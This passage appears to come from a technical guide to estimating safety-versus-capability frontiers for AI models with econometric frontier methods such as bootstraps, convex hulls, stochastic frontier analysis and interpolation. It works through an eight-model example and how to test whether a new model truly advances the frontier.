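They also tested how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true efficiency of a fixed point. The simulations had one input, one output, a curved frontier and no noise. The table gives the results for a hull with variable returns to scale.

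| Units in the sample | Smoothed bootstrap (%) | Redrawing units (%) | Redrawing efficiencies without smoothing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85.2 | 91.7 | 74.0 |
| 100 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 56.5 |
| 800 | 81.0 | 70.8 | 47.8 |

With ten units, redrawing units looks best, but its intervals were wider than the smoothed bootstrap's, and its bias estimates averaged about half as large and sometimes had the wrong sign. Its coverage also got worse as the sample grew. The smoothed bootstrap was more stable, but with ten units its intervals still missed the true value about three times as often as they should.

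Simar and Wilson suggest checking coverage by running a second bootstrap inside each repetition of the first. The original estimate serves as the known true value in the inner bootstrap, so the analyst can count how often the intervals contain it. If nominal 95% intervals contain it only 85% of the time, the analyst raises the nominal level until the intervals contain it 95% of the time.

### Subsampling

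Another repair is to draw only m units from the sample of n, with m smaller than n. Kneip, Simar and Wilson (2006), in *Asymptotics and Consistent Bootstraps for DEA Estimators in Non-parametric Frontier Models*, proved that this gives valid intervals in large samples. If m is much smaller than n, a draw seldom includes any particular corner of the hull, so the results no longer pile up at the original height. Smaller samples have larger errors, so the analyst has to scale down their differences from the original estimate. The hull's error shrinks at the rate n^(−2/3), so the scaling factor is (m/n)^(2/3).

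With eight models there is no good choice of m. At m = 4, a draw still includes G 41% of the time, and the hull is built from at most four models. Kneip and colleagues found no reliable way to choose m even in realistic samples, and they warn that a bad choice can be "catastrophic" for coverage. Subsampling is also a poor default for other problems. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) notes that the error of subsampling shrinks at the rate n^(−1/3), while the error of the ordinary bootstrap, where it works, shrinks at n^(−1/2) or faster.

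Kneip and colleagues also proved that a bootstrap works if it smooths both the distribution of the units and the frontier, though this is more complex and requires two bandwidths. Park and colleagues avoid resampling. They show that, under constant returns to scale, the hull's error in large samples depends on a single number, which combines the frontier's curvature with the density of units near it. An analyst can estimate that number and then simulate the error. The approximation was fairly good with 100 units, but eight models are too few to estimate either the curvature or the density well.

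### What the intervals leave out

The smoothed bootstrap and subsampling both assume that every measured score is attainable, so they always raise the frontier, even where lucky scores have already made it too high. If G's 80 is partly luck, the smoothed bootstrap still adds to it. Redrawing the scores allows for noise but not for missing models. An analyst with eight models can report the redraw interval and say in the text that f may be higher. Adding a bootstrap correction would suggest more precision than the data support.

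The bootstrap methods also treat models as independent draws from one population. Sibling models violate this assumption, as does a change in training methods that makes recent models safer than older ones. The basic smoothed bootstrap further assumes that efficiencies have the same distribution at every capability level. If the most capable models fall further short of the frontier than others, the correction will be too small at high capability and too large at low capability.

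None of the intervals accounts for bias in the test, because every redraw and bootstrap sample contains the same bias. The hull's intervals also assume that the true frontier bends outward. No interval extends past the most capable model.

### Where to spend more runs

More runs reduce noise. The number required to separate two models is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between them, so some models need many more runs than others. The table shows how many runs each model would need for the measured gap to equal 1.96 standard errors.

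| Pair | Gap (points) | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| F and G | 10 | 140 |
| A and C | 3 | 440 |
| B and C | 3 | 660 |
| E and G | 4 | 710 |
| D and E | 3 | 1,230 |

These are minimums, because even if the true gap equals the measured one, a new test of that size would reach the threshold only half the time. F and G already have enough runs. E is the best model to retest first because it is involved in two close comparisons. If the evaluator can do 1,600 more runs and the measured gaps hold, spreading the runs over all eight models would raise the probability that E is safer than D from 79% to 87%. Dividing them among D, E and G would raise it to 93%.

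*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) automates this kind of choice for arenas, where people vote between pairs of answers. The algorithm first compares every model with randomly chosen opponents a few times on each objective, such as coding or mathematics. It then calculates how clearly each model is on or off the frontier. For a dominated model, this is the largest margin by which some other model beats it on every objective. It stops testing models whose margins are large compared with the remaining error and roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons for the rest. It continues until it has classified every model, and it finds the correct frontier with a probability that the user sets, such as 95%.

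They tested it on votes from three arenas, with 35, 8 and 12 models. All the methods they compared found the right frontier every time, but methods that spread comparisons evenly needed 1.2 to 301 times as many comparisons as this one. The fairest baseline is a version of the same algorithm that never drops a model, which needed 4 to 17 times as many. In simulations where every dominated model was equally hard to classify, dropping models saved almost no comparisons.

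The method needs some changes for a safety–capability plot. It works with votes, whereas a safety test gives each model its own pass rate. It also excludes a model only if another is better on every objective, so a model that ties on one score stays on the frontier. Its guarantee requires a positive gap for every model, but no number of runs will separate two models that are truly equal. An evaluator should therefore choose a difference too small to matter, such as one point, and stop adding runs once they can detect a gap of that size.

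Which models to retest also depends on the purpose of the plot. Deciding whether D or E belongs on the frontier may take over a thousand runs of each, but if they are that close, the envelope's height is nearly the same either way. An evaluator who cares mainly about the height should retest the models that determine it, especially G and H, whose scores have the larger errors.

Retesting only the models that scored well introduces its own bias if the evaluator pools old and new runs, because the old runs still include the luck that got those models selected. Using only the new runs for the published score avoids this. An evaluator who cannot do new runs can split the existing ones, choosing the best model on 100 runs and scoring it on the other 100. The score is then right on average for the chosen model, but its standard error is about 40% larger than it would be with all 200 runs.

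## Reading the frontier between models and past the last one

A developer planning a model of capability 58, or a regulator worried about one of capability 85, needs the frontier's height at a point where nobody has tested a model. In the eight-model example, 58 is midway between E and G, and 85 is ten points past H. The estimators give these heights, in percent:

| Estimator | At 58 | At 85 |
|---|---|---|
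| Staircase | 80 | none |
| Upper convex hull | 83.4 | none |
| High-quantile line | 83.4 | 72.0 |
| Standard SFA (here plain regression) | 76.2 | 61.5 |
| Known-noise SFA | 82.1 | 67.4 |
| Known-noise SFA, in log-odds | 84.1 | 62.8 |
| Corrected least squares | 84.3 | 69.7 |
| One-piece quadratic envelope | 84.2 | 67.5 |

### Why the estimates at 58 differ

The staircase assumes only free disposal, so its value of 80 comes from G alone, and E's higher score just to the left does not raise it. The hull also assumes that mixtures of models are attainable, so its value of 83.4 is the safety score of a mixture of C and G. The high-quantile line gives the same value because it passes through the same two models, so it does not independently confirm the hull's estimate.

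Plain regression, known-noise SFA and corrected least squares give parallel lines that differ only in how much of the scatter they count as shortfall. Standard SFA counts none and gives the same line as plain regression. Its estimate of 76.2 is below the staircase, so it can be right only if G's score of 80 was partly luck. Known-noise SFA raises the line by 5.9 points, and corrected least squares, which assumes no noise, raises it by 8.2.

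All the estimates except plain regression's are between 80 and 84.3. That range is about one and a half times the standard error of G's score, so at 58, choosing among these estimators changes the result little more than the noise in a single test does.

### What the assumptions alone allow

Leaving noise aside, suppose only that the frontier never rises and that E and G are on it. Its height at 58 must then be between 80 and 84. The same reasoning appears in work on cost curves that are expensive to evaluate, such as those for planning radiation therapy, by ten Eikelder and van Amerongen (2021), in *Resource allocation problems with expensive function evaluations*. For models known to be on a falling frontier, their bounds are

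max{Sᵢ : cᵢ ≥ c} ≤ f(c) ≤ min{Sᵢ : cᵢ ≤ c}

The left-hand side is the staircase. The right-hand side is a second staircase, which stays at each model's score until the next model.

A frontier that bends outward has different bounds between two neighbouring points. It cannot be below the straight line that joins them. It also cannot be above the line through the two points to the left, or the line through the two points to the right, when either is extended into the gap. If the frontier at 58 were above the extended line from A through C, a straight line from A to the frontier at 58 would pass above C, and the frontier would bend inward there. *A method for approximating univariate convex functions using only function value evaluations* (Siem, den Hertog and Hoffmann, 2007) proves these bounds for curves that bend the other way, and turning the result upside down gives the version used here.

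With A, C, G and H on the frontier, the limits at 58 are:

- at least 93 − (13/31) × 23 = 83.4, from the line joining C and G
- at most 93 − (3/15) × 23 = 88.4, from the line through A and C
- at most 80 + 2 × 8 = 96, from the line through G and H

The range is therefore 83.4 to 88.4. It overlaps the earlier range between 83.4 and 84, but an analyst shouldn't combine them, because no curve satisfies both sets of assumptions. They conflict at E's capability of 50, where the first set puts the frontier at exactly 84 and the second puts it between 86.7 and 90. Either E has a shortfall of 2.7 to 6 points, or the frontier bends inward near E. The gap of 2.7 points has a standard error of 3.1, so we can't tell from the scores which is true.

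The lower bounds are more reliable than the upper bounds. The lower bound of 80 assumes only that G's score is attainable and that a developer can make a model worse. The upper bound of 84 assumes that E has no shortfall, which nobody can observe. If E fell 5 points short, the bound would be 89. The upper bound of 88.4 is even more sensitive to shortfall, and would rise by 2.5 points for each point C fell short.

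Economists have long used bounds of this kind. Varian (1984), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis*, showed how to recover estimates of a firm's technology from its behaviour without assuming a formula. Briec, Kerstens and Vanden Eeckaut (2004) describe the convex hull as an inner bound on the true technology when that technology is convex. Manski (1997), in *Monotone Treatment Response*, studies a related problem in statistics, asking which response curves are possible for each person given one observed treatment and outcome. That problem is easier in one respect, because each person's curve must pass through the observed outcome, whereas the frontier on a safety chart can pass well above a tested model.

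### Smooth curves through the gap

Some analysts prefer a smooth curve to a range, but *Mind the Approximation* (2026), a study of compressing vision models, warns that ordinary cubic splines can create false minima between measured points. In the eight-model example, a natural cubic spline through A, C, E, G and H falls to 83.8 at capability 52 and then climbs to 84.1 at 58, falsely implying that more capability makes models safer over that interval.

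Monotone cubic interpolation (PCHIP) prevents this by limiting the slope at each point. *The Bjøntegaard Bible* (2023), a guide to comparing video codecs, explains that each interior slope is a harmonic mean of the slopes on either side, which favours the shallower one. At E, the neighbouring slopes are −0.60 and −0.25, so the curve's slope is about −0.35. At capability 58, the curve through the five undominated models is at 82.2, and a straight line from E to G is at 82. A PCHIP curve through only the hull's corners is at 85.2. Whether E is on the frontier therefore affects the estimate more than how the analyst smooths the curve.

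Measured gains from PCHIP over straight-line interpolation vary. *R2-Router* (Xue, Lou and colleagues, 2026) predicted how the quality of a model's answers changes with their allowed length. With eight lengths as fixed points, the prediction error at other lengths was 0.05 for PCHIP and 0.09 for straight lines, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. However, each curve describes a single model, and the paper's main results used all 16 measured lengths without interpolation. In *Mind the Approximation*, a cubic method that preserved the curve's direction performed only marginally better than straight lines.

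Assuming a smooth curve adds little information about the frontier between two models. *SplineSketch* (2025), which uses PCHIP to summarise large data sets, proves that a cubic that never falls between two points can be anywhere from 6.7% to 93.3% of the way up at their midpoint. Since 58 is the midpoint between E and G, a falling cubic could be anywhere from 80.3 to 83.7 there, which is only about half a point narrower than the original four-point range. PCHIP gives a single value because it sets slopes by a particular rule, and nothing in the safety data supports that rule over another.

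### Past the most capable model

The staircase and the hull stop at H because no tested model shows what is attainable beyond it. The quality–cost hull of Hu and colleagues extends flat to any budget, because a developer can spend more without improving quality. Adding capability is harder, so the safety frontier extends flat only to the left of A.

Fitted lines continue past H whether or not the data support them. The three parallel lines each fall 14.6 points from 58 to 85, so the spread between them is 8.2 points in both places, and their agreement at 85 isn't evidence that they are accurate. Even if the frontier were straight, the standard error of the regression line would double from 2.1 points at 58 to 4.2 at 85. Every fitted curve in the table except plain regression puts the frontier at 85 above H's score of 62, which implies that H falls short of the frontier.

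If the frontier bends outward and G and H are both on it, it must fall at least as steeply after H as it does between them, which is 2 points of safety per point of capability. Its safety score at a capability of 85 can then be at most 62 − 2 × 10 = 42, about 20 to 30 points below the fitted values.

The disagreement is mostly about H. Each point of shortfall at H would raise the limit by 2.1 points, so a shortfall of 9.7 points, the known-noise method's estimate, would raise it from 42 to about 62. Noise in G and H also gives the limit a standard error of 7.9 points.

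A curve that fits well is no solution. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *VL-RouterBench*, compared routers for 17 models that handle images and text. They summarised the trade-off between accuracy and cost with an exponential saturation curve,

y = a(1 − e^(−bx)) + c

where x is cost and y is accuracy. They read a + c as the highest accuracy attainable with an unlimited budget. To check the fit they used R², the share of variance that the curve explains, which measures its accuracy at the points already used to fit it.

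For the eight-model example, x can be the capability given up relative to H, which puts H at zero and capability 85 at −10. The table shows the least-squares fit to the five undominated models for each of three values of b. The middle value gives the best fit overall.

| b | R² | Ceiling, a + c (%) | Height at 58 (%) | Height at 85 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.937 | 104 | 81 | 52 |
| 0.056 | 0.953 | 96 | 83 | 39 |
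| 0.08 | 0.945 | 93 | 85 | 24 |

All three curves have an R² of about 0.94 or 0.95. They differ by about 4 points at 58 but by 28 at 85, and the first has an impossible ceiling.

Even with a large data set, an analyst still has to choose a formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues argue in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) that no simple family of curves describes every task, because some scores rise with scale while others level off or fall. In their tests on 66 tasks, logistic curves predicted accuracy with a mean error of 3.56%, compared with 1.99% for a neural network trained on the histories of other models. An analyst with eight safety scores has no comparable collection of histories to train on.

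Some researchers avoid extrapolation. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares routers by averaging the height of each router's hull over a range of costs they all share.

The eight models support some conditional statements about more capable ones. Under free disposal, the frontier cannot be higher at 85 than at 75. If H has no shortfall, the frontier at 85 is at most 62, and if the frontier also bends outward, it is at most 42. None of these assumptions gives a minimum above zero. An evaluator can therefore publish an upper limit with the assumptions it depends on, but has no basis for predicting how safe the best model at 85 would be.

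### Gaps within a family and across developers

If E and G were two sizes of one model family, the developer could train a size in between with the same data and methods. That model's shortfall would probably be similar to theirs, so a line between E and G would be a reasonable forecast of its score. The line would describe one developer's methods, and the frontier could still be well above it. If E and G came from different developers, the line would not even describe a single method.

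*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found a regular trend within each of five model families. It studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Every model was within 0.018 of its own family's line, but the lines had different slopes. Doubling a model's size multiplied the probe's error by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family and by 0.93 in Ministral-3. Over three doublings, the error would fall to 44% of its starting value in Qwen3.5 and 80% in Ministral-3, so an analyst who used the wrong family's slope would be off by nearly a factor of two. These results concern probe accuracy, and the safety of the models themselves may be less regular.

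Studies of performance also support keeping families separate. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) cites large errors from applying one family's trend to a structurally different family. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a comparison in which a simple law based on training compute, with a separate starting level for each family, predicted slightly better than the paper's more elaborate law. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a law to a family's smallest members and uses it to predict the larger ones.

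The evidence is mixed for behaviour closer to safety. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models in six families. Family explained nearly all the variation in how robust the models' moral judgments were, and size had no effect. The paper attributes this to post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour. For a trait like this, other models in its family would be a better guide to a model's behaviour than an unrelated model with the same capability.

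Models that share a name don't always behave similarly. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by only one point on a reading test, but their robustness scores were 78% and 56%. On another test, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Flash, which come from different developers, both scored 43% for performance, and their robustness scores were 56% and 57%.

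Larger models in the same family can also be worse at safety tasks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested models that detect harmful prompts. ShieldGemma's accuracy fell from 62.4% with 2 billion parameters to 54.7% with 9 billion, and LlamaGuard-3's fell from 59.9% with 1 billion to 48.4% with 8 billion. An analyst can see only the direction of a trend from two sizes, and needs at least a third to check whether it follows a straight line.

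### Which model to test next

One way to choose is to find where the bounds are furthest apart. The table gives the greatest height of each gap, in points of safety, and its area, in points of safety times points of capability. The last two columns assume that the frontier both falls and bends outward, which excludes E.

| Gap | Height, falling only | Area, falling only | Height, outward bend | Area, outward bend |
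|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 3 | 45 | 1.6 | 12 |
| C to E | 9 | 135 | – | – |
| E to G | 4 | 64 | – | – |
| C to G | – | – | 6.0 | 93 |
| G to H | 18 | 162 | 14.2 | 64 |

Under either assumption, the frontier's height between existing models is least certain between G and H, so a new model with a capability of about 70 would be the most useful. If it scored 76 on safety, it would raise the staircase by 14 points and the hull by 4. It would also make the drop to H steeper, which would lower the outward-bend limit at a capability of 85 from 42 to 34.

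Choosing by area gives a different answer if the frontier bends outward. Siem and colleagues suggest halving the interval with the greatest uncertainty. Measured by area, that interval is the gap from C to G. Its midpoint is 50.5, almost exactly where E already is, but E did not narrow the bounds because its score was below the hull.

In the problem that Siem and colleagues study, evaluating a function at a point gives its height there, but testing a model gives only a lower bound on the frontier's height, apart from noise. Rote shows that several rules for choosing points on a convex curve reduce the error in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of points, so doubling the number of points divides the error by four. Evaluators should expect slower progress, because many of the models they test will fall below the frontier.

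The best candidate is therefore a model that lies in a wide gap and is likely to be close to the frontier. A larger sibling of G would be a sensible choice, since G is exceptionally safe for its capability and the sibling may share its methods. Running H at a lower effort setting would be cheaper, but if H has a large shortfall, the weaker setting probably has one too. In either case, a score below 62 would leave the bounds unchanged.

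If a model more capable than H is available, it should usually be tested first, because the bounds past H run from zero to 62. A score of 50 at capability 85 would set a minimum of 50 for capabilities from 75 to 85. It would also show that G and H cannot both be on an outward-bending frontier.

A narrower gap can matter more than the widest one because, as ten Eikelder and van Amerongen note, some parts of a curve may be irrelevant to the decision. A developer who needs a capability of at least 58 should look for a model that meets that requirement and might score above 80 on safety. Such a model is more likely to exist near a capability of 58 than near 75.

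### How newer models date the curve

Lower bounds stay valid longer than upper bounds. If G's score of 80 was attainable this year, it will still be attainable next year on the same test. The upper bounds apply only to the methods developers have now, so a new training method could produce a model that scores 90 at capability 58, above both the 84 and the 88.4 derived earlier.

Some parts of a curve can also go out of date before others. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, curves fitted to an older leaderboard generally stayed above the best scores of models released up to March 2026. Most of the exceptions were in mathematics, where the boundary rose mainly for models with the most training compute and hardly moved for smaller ones. If safety methods improved in the same way, the right-hand end of a safety frontier would go out of date first.

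An evaluator can print the newest model's release date on the chart and keep the old curve for comparison when new models arrive. If many of the new models score above the old curve, it needs refitting and its upper bounds no longer hold.

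## Choosing an estimator and judging a claimed advance

Estimates of the eight-model frontier at capability 58 range from 76 to 84 depending on the estimator, so an evaluator needs some basis for choosing one. Simulations provide a basis because a researcher can invent a frontier, draw units below it, add noise and check how closely each method recovers the invented frontier. Nobody can run this check on real factories or AI models, because their true frontier is unknown.

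### What the simulations found

Banker, Gorr and Gadh (1993) compared a regression method with DEA on simulated data and found that measurement error was critical to the result. They called the regression method corrected least squares, but Krüger (2011), in *A Monte Carlo Study of Old and New Frontier Methods*, explains that it was SFA. The samples had 25, 50, 100 or 200 units, with low or high noise, and one measure was the average absolute error in the estimated efficiencies. By Krüger's account, SFA did better with 50 or more units and large noise, while DEA did better with 25 units and small noise. Both did badly when the noise was large. The experiment used only five simulated samples per setting, which is too few to tell which method is better when their results are close.

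Badunenko, Henderson and Kumbhakar (2011), in *When, Where and How to Perform Efficiency Estimation*, ran 2,000 samples per setting. They compared a form of SFA that fits a flexible curve with a form of DEA that uses subsampling to correct for missing units. Their samples had 50, 100 or 200 units, and the ratio of shortfall to noise (σᵤ/σᵥ) was 5, 1 or 0.2. These are typical results for 50 units, with the root-mean-square error in points of efficiency:

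| Shortfall-to-noise ratio | Error, SFA | Error, DEA | True values inside SFA's 95% intervals (%) | True values inside DEA's 95% intervals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 92 | 72 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 92 | 34 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 78 | 22 |

DEA did better than SFA when shortfalls were much larger than the noise, and clearly better in a separate test without noise. SFA did better in the other two rows, although DEA still estimated the best units' efficiency better when the ratio was 1. Neither method was useful in the last row, where shortfalls were so small that calling every unit fully efficient would have given an error of only about 1 point.

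Larger samples made DEA less accurate. At a ratio of 1, going from 50 units to 200 raised DEA's error from 3.2 points to 6.2, because more lucky scores pushed up the hull. SFA's error fell from 2.0 points to 1.2.

*The StoNED age* (Andor and Hesse, 2014) added StoNED to the comparison of DEA and SFA. In the working-paper version, the choice without noise was still between DEA and SFA, but with noise, a version of StoNED became a promising alternative to SFA. That version separates noise from shortfall by pseudolikelihood, which fits the curve first and then applies SFA's likelihood to the residuals. In *Pseudolikelihood Estimation of the Stochastic Frontier Model*, Andor and Parmeter found that pseudolikelihood performs almost as well as full maximum likelihood in ordinary SFA.

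Krüger tested the widest range of methods, with 1,000 samples per setting and 50 to 200 units. The table gives the mean absolute error, in points of efficiency, for 50 units. The average shortfall in that case was about 14 points.

| Method | Shortfall-to-noise ratio 4 | Shortfall-to-noise ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SFA | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| DEA, constant returns | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| DEA, variable returns | 4.6 | 7.7 |
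| Corrected least squares | 5.9 | 12.5 |
| Free disposal hull (staircase) | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| Order-m | 12.6 | 12.1 |
| Order-alpha | 12.4 | 12.0 |

The partial frontiers did little better than calling every unit efficient. They never beat SFA or the staircase on this measure, even when Krüger added outliers, which they are designed to resist. Extra noise hurt corrected least squares the most, as we would expect, since a single residual sets the height of its whole curve.

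### How much carries over to eight models

None of this research was designed for a set of eight models. Even the smallest of these samples, 25 units, is about three times that size, and 50 is about six times. Ren and colleagues analysed 26 chat models, just above the smallest sample size. *Internal Meta-Analysis for Monte Carlo Simulations* (Andor, Bernstein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 39 simulation studies of efficiency methods, of which 72% used samples of 50, 69% used 100 and 54% used 200.

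SFA's results also look better than an analyst could expect in practice. Krüger and Badunenko et al. both discarded samples with the wrong skewness and drew new ones, which an evaluator with only eight models can't do. By Simar and Wilson's count, about 38% of samples of 50 would have the wrong skewness at a ratio of 1. When Badunenko et al. kept those samples, SFA rated nearly every unit in them as fully efficient.

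Results also depend on the choice of simulated world, which Andor and colleagues warn is partly arbitrary. Krüger's simulated frontiers were smooth, and the SFA formula could match them exactly in most scenarios, which he acknowledges favoured SFA. His units also had two inputs, which puts the staircase at a disadvantage. On a safety–capability chart, lost capability is the only input, so the staircase's error shrinks faster as units are added.

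Researchers disagree about whether SFA can separate noise from shortfall, the main advantage claimed for it. In the 1999 study *Efficiency estimation and error decomposition in the stochastic frontier model*, Ruggiero concluded that it does not separate them accurately. Krüger, who based his settings partly on Ruggiero's, says his results do not confirm the criticism. Krüger's study had ten times as many replications but excluded the samples in which SFA fails most completely.

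For a small set of models, the shortfall-to-noise ratio matters more than the method. Badunenko and colleagues advise estimating the ratio first and giving up on efficiency scores if it is small, but the ratio is itself hard to estimate. In their own simulations with 50 units, the typical estimate was about 1.2 when the true ratio was 0.2 and about 1.5 when it was 1, so an analyst could easily judge a data set adequate when it is too noisy to use.

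AI evaluators have an advantage here because they can calculate the noise from run counts. With the known-noise method, the eight models' ratio is 2.8, which falls between the first two rows of Badunenko and colleagues' table. But if the runs were correlated repeats of 40 scenarios, as in the earlier example, the ratio would be only 0.9. Finding out how the test was built may therefore matter more than choosing between SFA and DEA.

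Large samples don't guarantee agreement either. Badunenko and colleagues applied SFA and DEA to 3,249 Norwegian forest owners, for whom the estimated ratio was 1.2. The two sets of efficiency scores had a correlation of −0.87, so owners who scored high by one method tended to score low by the other. For 473 American manufacturing industries, where the estimated ratio was almost zero, SFA gave every industry an efficiency of 0.9998, while DEA's scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.76.

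### A table of choices

The cut-offs below are rough judgements, not results from the simulations. "Low noise" means that the standard errors are no more than about half the scatter of the scores around a fitted trend. The eight models only just qualify, with standard errors of 2.6 points and a scatter of 5.2.

| Situation | Choice | Reason | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under about 20 models, low noise, one model must do the whole job | Staircase, with an interval from redrawn scores | It assumes only that developers can make a model worse | It is too low wherever nobody has built a good model |
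| Under about 20 models, low noise, mixing is possible and only averages matter | Upper convex hull | A mixture of existing models can reach every point on it | It describes a system of several models, and mixing fails against rare catastrophes and repeated attacks |
| Under about 20 models, high noise | More runs or new scenarios first; until then, an average curve labelled as one | No method did well in simulations when noise was dominant | An average curve is not a frontier, and new runs cost money |
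| About 20 to several hundred models, noise known from run counts | SFA with known noise | It does not have to infer the noise from the skewness of the residuals | It mistakes a bend in the frontier for shortfall |
| At least 50 models, noise unknown | SFA or StoNED, with the hull beside it | Both allow for luck, and both did well in noisy simulations | They often find no shortfall where it exists |
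| Many hundreds of models | High-quantile curve | One lucky score barely moves it | The quantile nearest the frontier depends on the balance of noise and shortfall |
| A value in a gap | A range, with the staircase or hull as its lower end | The lower end rests on results that developers have already achieved | The upper end assumes that the neighbouring models have no shortfall |
| A value past the last model | An upper limit, with its assumptions | The data give no minimum there | The limit may be too loose to guide a decision |

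The last two rows apply to any estimator chosen from the rows above. For the eight models, the choice is between the staircase and the hull, and it depends on whether the user can mix models. A hospital that must certify a single model should use the staircase. A company that already routes requests among several models, and cares about the average number of unsafe answers, could use the hull.

A staircase ignores noise completely, so despite the table's advice against SFA in small sets, the known-noise version is a reasonable second curve to draw, even for eight models. It is fragile as the main estimate because it depends so heavily on G.

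### Testing model J

Suppose a developer releases a ninth model, J, and claims that the model has moved the frontier. J has a capability score of 58 and a safety score of 86, based on 172 safe runs out of 200. The safety score has a standard error of 2.5 points.

An evaluator should rebuild the frontier without J before comparing J with it. If J were included, the staircase and the hull would both pass through J, so its lead over them would be zero. The regression line would also move towards J, cutting J's lead over it from 9.8 points to 8.4.

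| Curve through A to H | Height at 58 | J's lead (points) | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression line | 76.2 | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Staircase | 80 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Upper convex hull | 83.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

The standard errors combine the noise in J's score with the error in the curve. For the staircase, the curve's error is the error in G's score, so the combined error is √(2.45² + 2.83²) = 3.74, and 6/3.74 = 1.6.

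The three leads compare J with different baselines. The regression line describes the average model, so J's lead over it is good evidence that J is safer than average for its capability. It is weak evidence that J advances the frontier, because G was already 8.2 points above the same line. The staircase compares J with G, the safest existing model that is at least as capable as J. If all true scores were equally plausible before the test, the probability that J is safer than G is about 95%. The hull compares J with a mixture of C and G, and the probability that J is safer than that mixture is only about 79% under the same assumption.

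Someone who needs a single model with a capability of at least 58 should choose J, because it is probably safer than G and there is no reason to prefer G. Announcing a new frontier requires stronger evidence. If the measured gap held, J and G would each need about 300 runs for J's lead over G to reach 1.96 standard errors. For J's lead over the hull to reach the same threshold, J, C and G would each need about 1,170 runs.

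For comparison, the table also applies the same test to the older models, showing how far each model lies above or below a curve estimated without it.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | +3 | −3 | +9 | −3 | +4 | −10 | +18 | – | +6 |
| Upper convex hull | +3 | −4.4 | +2.2 | −9.1 | −2.7 | −11.7 | +10.1 | – | +2.6 |
| Regression line | −1.3 | −3.3 | +5.3 | −4.4 | +4.0 | −5.1 | +11.0 | −8.5 | +9.8 |

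H has no value in the first two rows because no other model is as capable. Of the seven remaining models, four beat the staircase drawn through the other models, and two of those four beat it by more than J does. G beats every curve by more than J does. J is a good model, but nothing in these rows shows that it departs from the earlier trend.

A new model will often beat a staircase even when methods have not improved. If J is just one more draw from the same population as the other eight models, any of the nine is equally likely to be the newest, so the chance that J is undominated equals the average share of undominated models in a set of nine. That share would be about 31% if safety and capability were independent. It would be higher in a set like this one, where safety falls as capability rises and five of the eight models are undominated.

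### Why the curve must come before the score

A developer who wanted to promote J could report that it beats the expected safety score by 9.8 points, or 3 standard errors. A competitor could fit corrected least squares to the same eight models and report a lead of 1.7 points. Both calculations would be correct. Known-noise SFA would give a lead of 3.9 points, but the average shortfall it estimates could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 15 points, which would put J between 7 points above the frontier and 5 points below it.

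Choosing among these curves after seeing J's score is an abuse because it makes the stated error rate meaningless. A 5% threshold limits false alarms to 5% only if the analyst would have used the same test whatever the result. The regression line is especially easy to beat. A new model exactly as safe as G, with a true score of 80, would beat it by at least 1.96 standard errors nearly one time in five. An analyst can also choose among capability indexes, safety tests and axis scales, and each added option raises the chance of finding a combination that favors the new model.

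An evaluator can use several estimators if a fixed rule determines which result counts. Badunenko and colleagues describe how Germany's energy regulator, in a programme that began in 2009, calculated each network operator's efficiency with both SFA and DEA and used the higher figure. This rule is lenient, but it is fixed and applies to every operator. An evaluator of AI models could adopt a strict rule and credit a new model only with its smallest lead over several curves named in advance. By that rule, J's lead over the curves discussed here is 1.7 points.

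The evaluator should publish the estimator, the axes and the threshold before testing the new model. If the score is already known, the next best option is to report the model's lead over every curve the evaluator considered.

### Testing many new models

Testing many models can produce false alarms even when the curve is fixed in advance. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 new models near capability 58, each exactly as safe as G, and announces an advance whenever one leads G by at least 1.6 standard errors. Each model has about a 5.5% chance of reaching that threshold by luck, and the chance that at least one does is about 36%.

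With 20 independent comparisons it would be 68%. The figure is lower here because all 20 models are compared with the same measured score for G, which also makes false alarms cluster. If G's 200 runs happened to make it look worse than it is, several new models could appear to move the frontier at once, and retesting G would remove all of those false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons raises the threshold to about 2.8 standard errors, well above J's 1.6. It is stricter than necessary when the comparisons share a benchmark, but it is simple and does not depend on how strongly the comparisons are related. Another option is to use the first test as a screen, then rerun both G and any model that passes, and judge that model using only the new runs.

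Judging a claimed advance requires knowing how many models the developer tested, including any that were never released. If J's developer tested five equally safe checkpoints and published the best, luck alone would raise J's score by nearly 3 points, which is more than its lead over the hull. Outsiders cannot correct for this unless the developer discloses the number of checkpoints.

### Moving along the frontier and moving it

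A model moves along the frontier when it gains on one score and loses about as much on the other as we would expect from existing models. Suppose G's developer released a successor with a capability of 50 and a safety score of 86. The developer could truthfully advertise a 6-point gain in safety, but the hull is already at 86.7 for a capability of 50, so the successor would have traded capability for safety at the usual rate.

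J's 6-point safety lead over G can be divided in the same way. J is 8 points less capable than G, and along the hull from G to C, each point of capability lost gains 0.42 points of safety. Moving along the hull would therefore account for 3.4 points of the lead, and the other 2.6 points are J's lead over the hull.

This division makes sense only if users can actually mix C and G. A user who can run only one model and needs a capability of 58 could not have gotten those 3.4 points from any existing model. For that user, the whole 6 points would be a gain if the gap is not due to chance.

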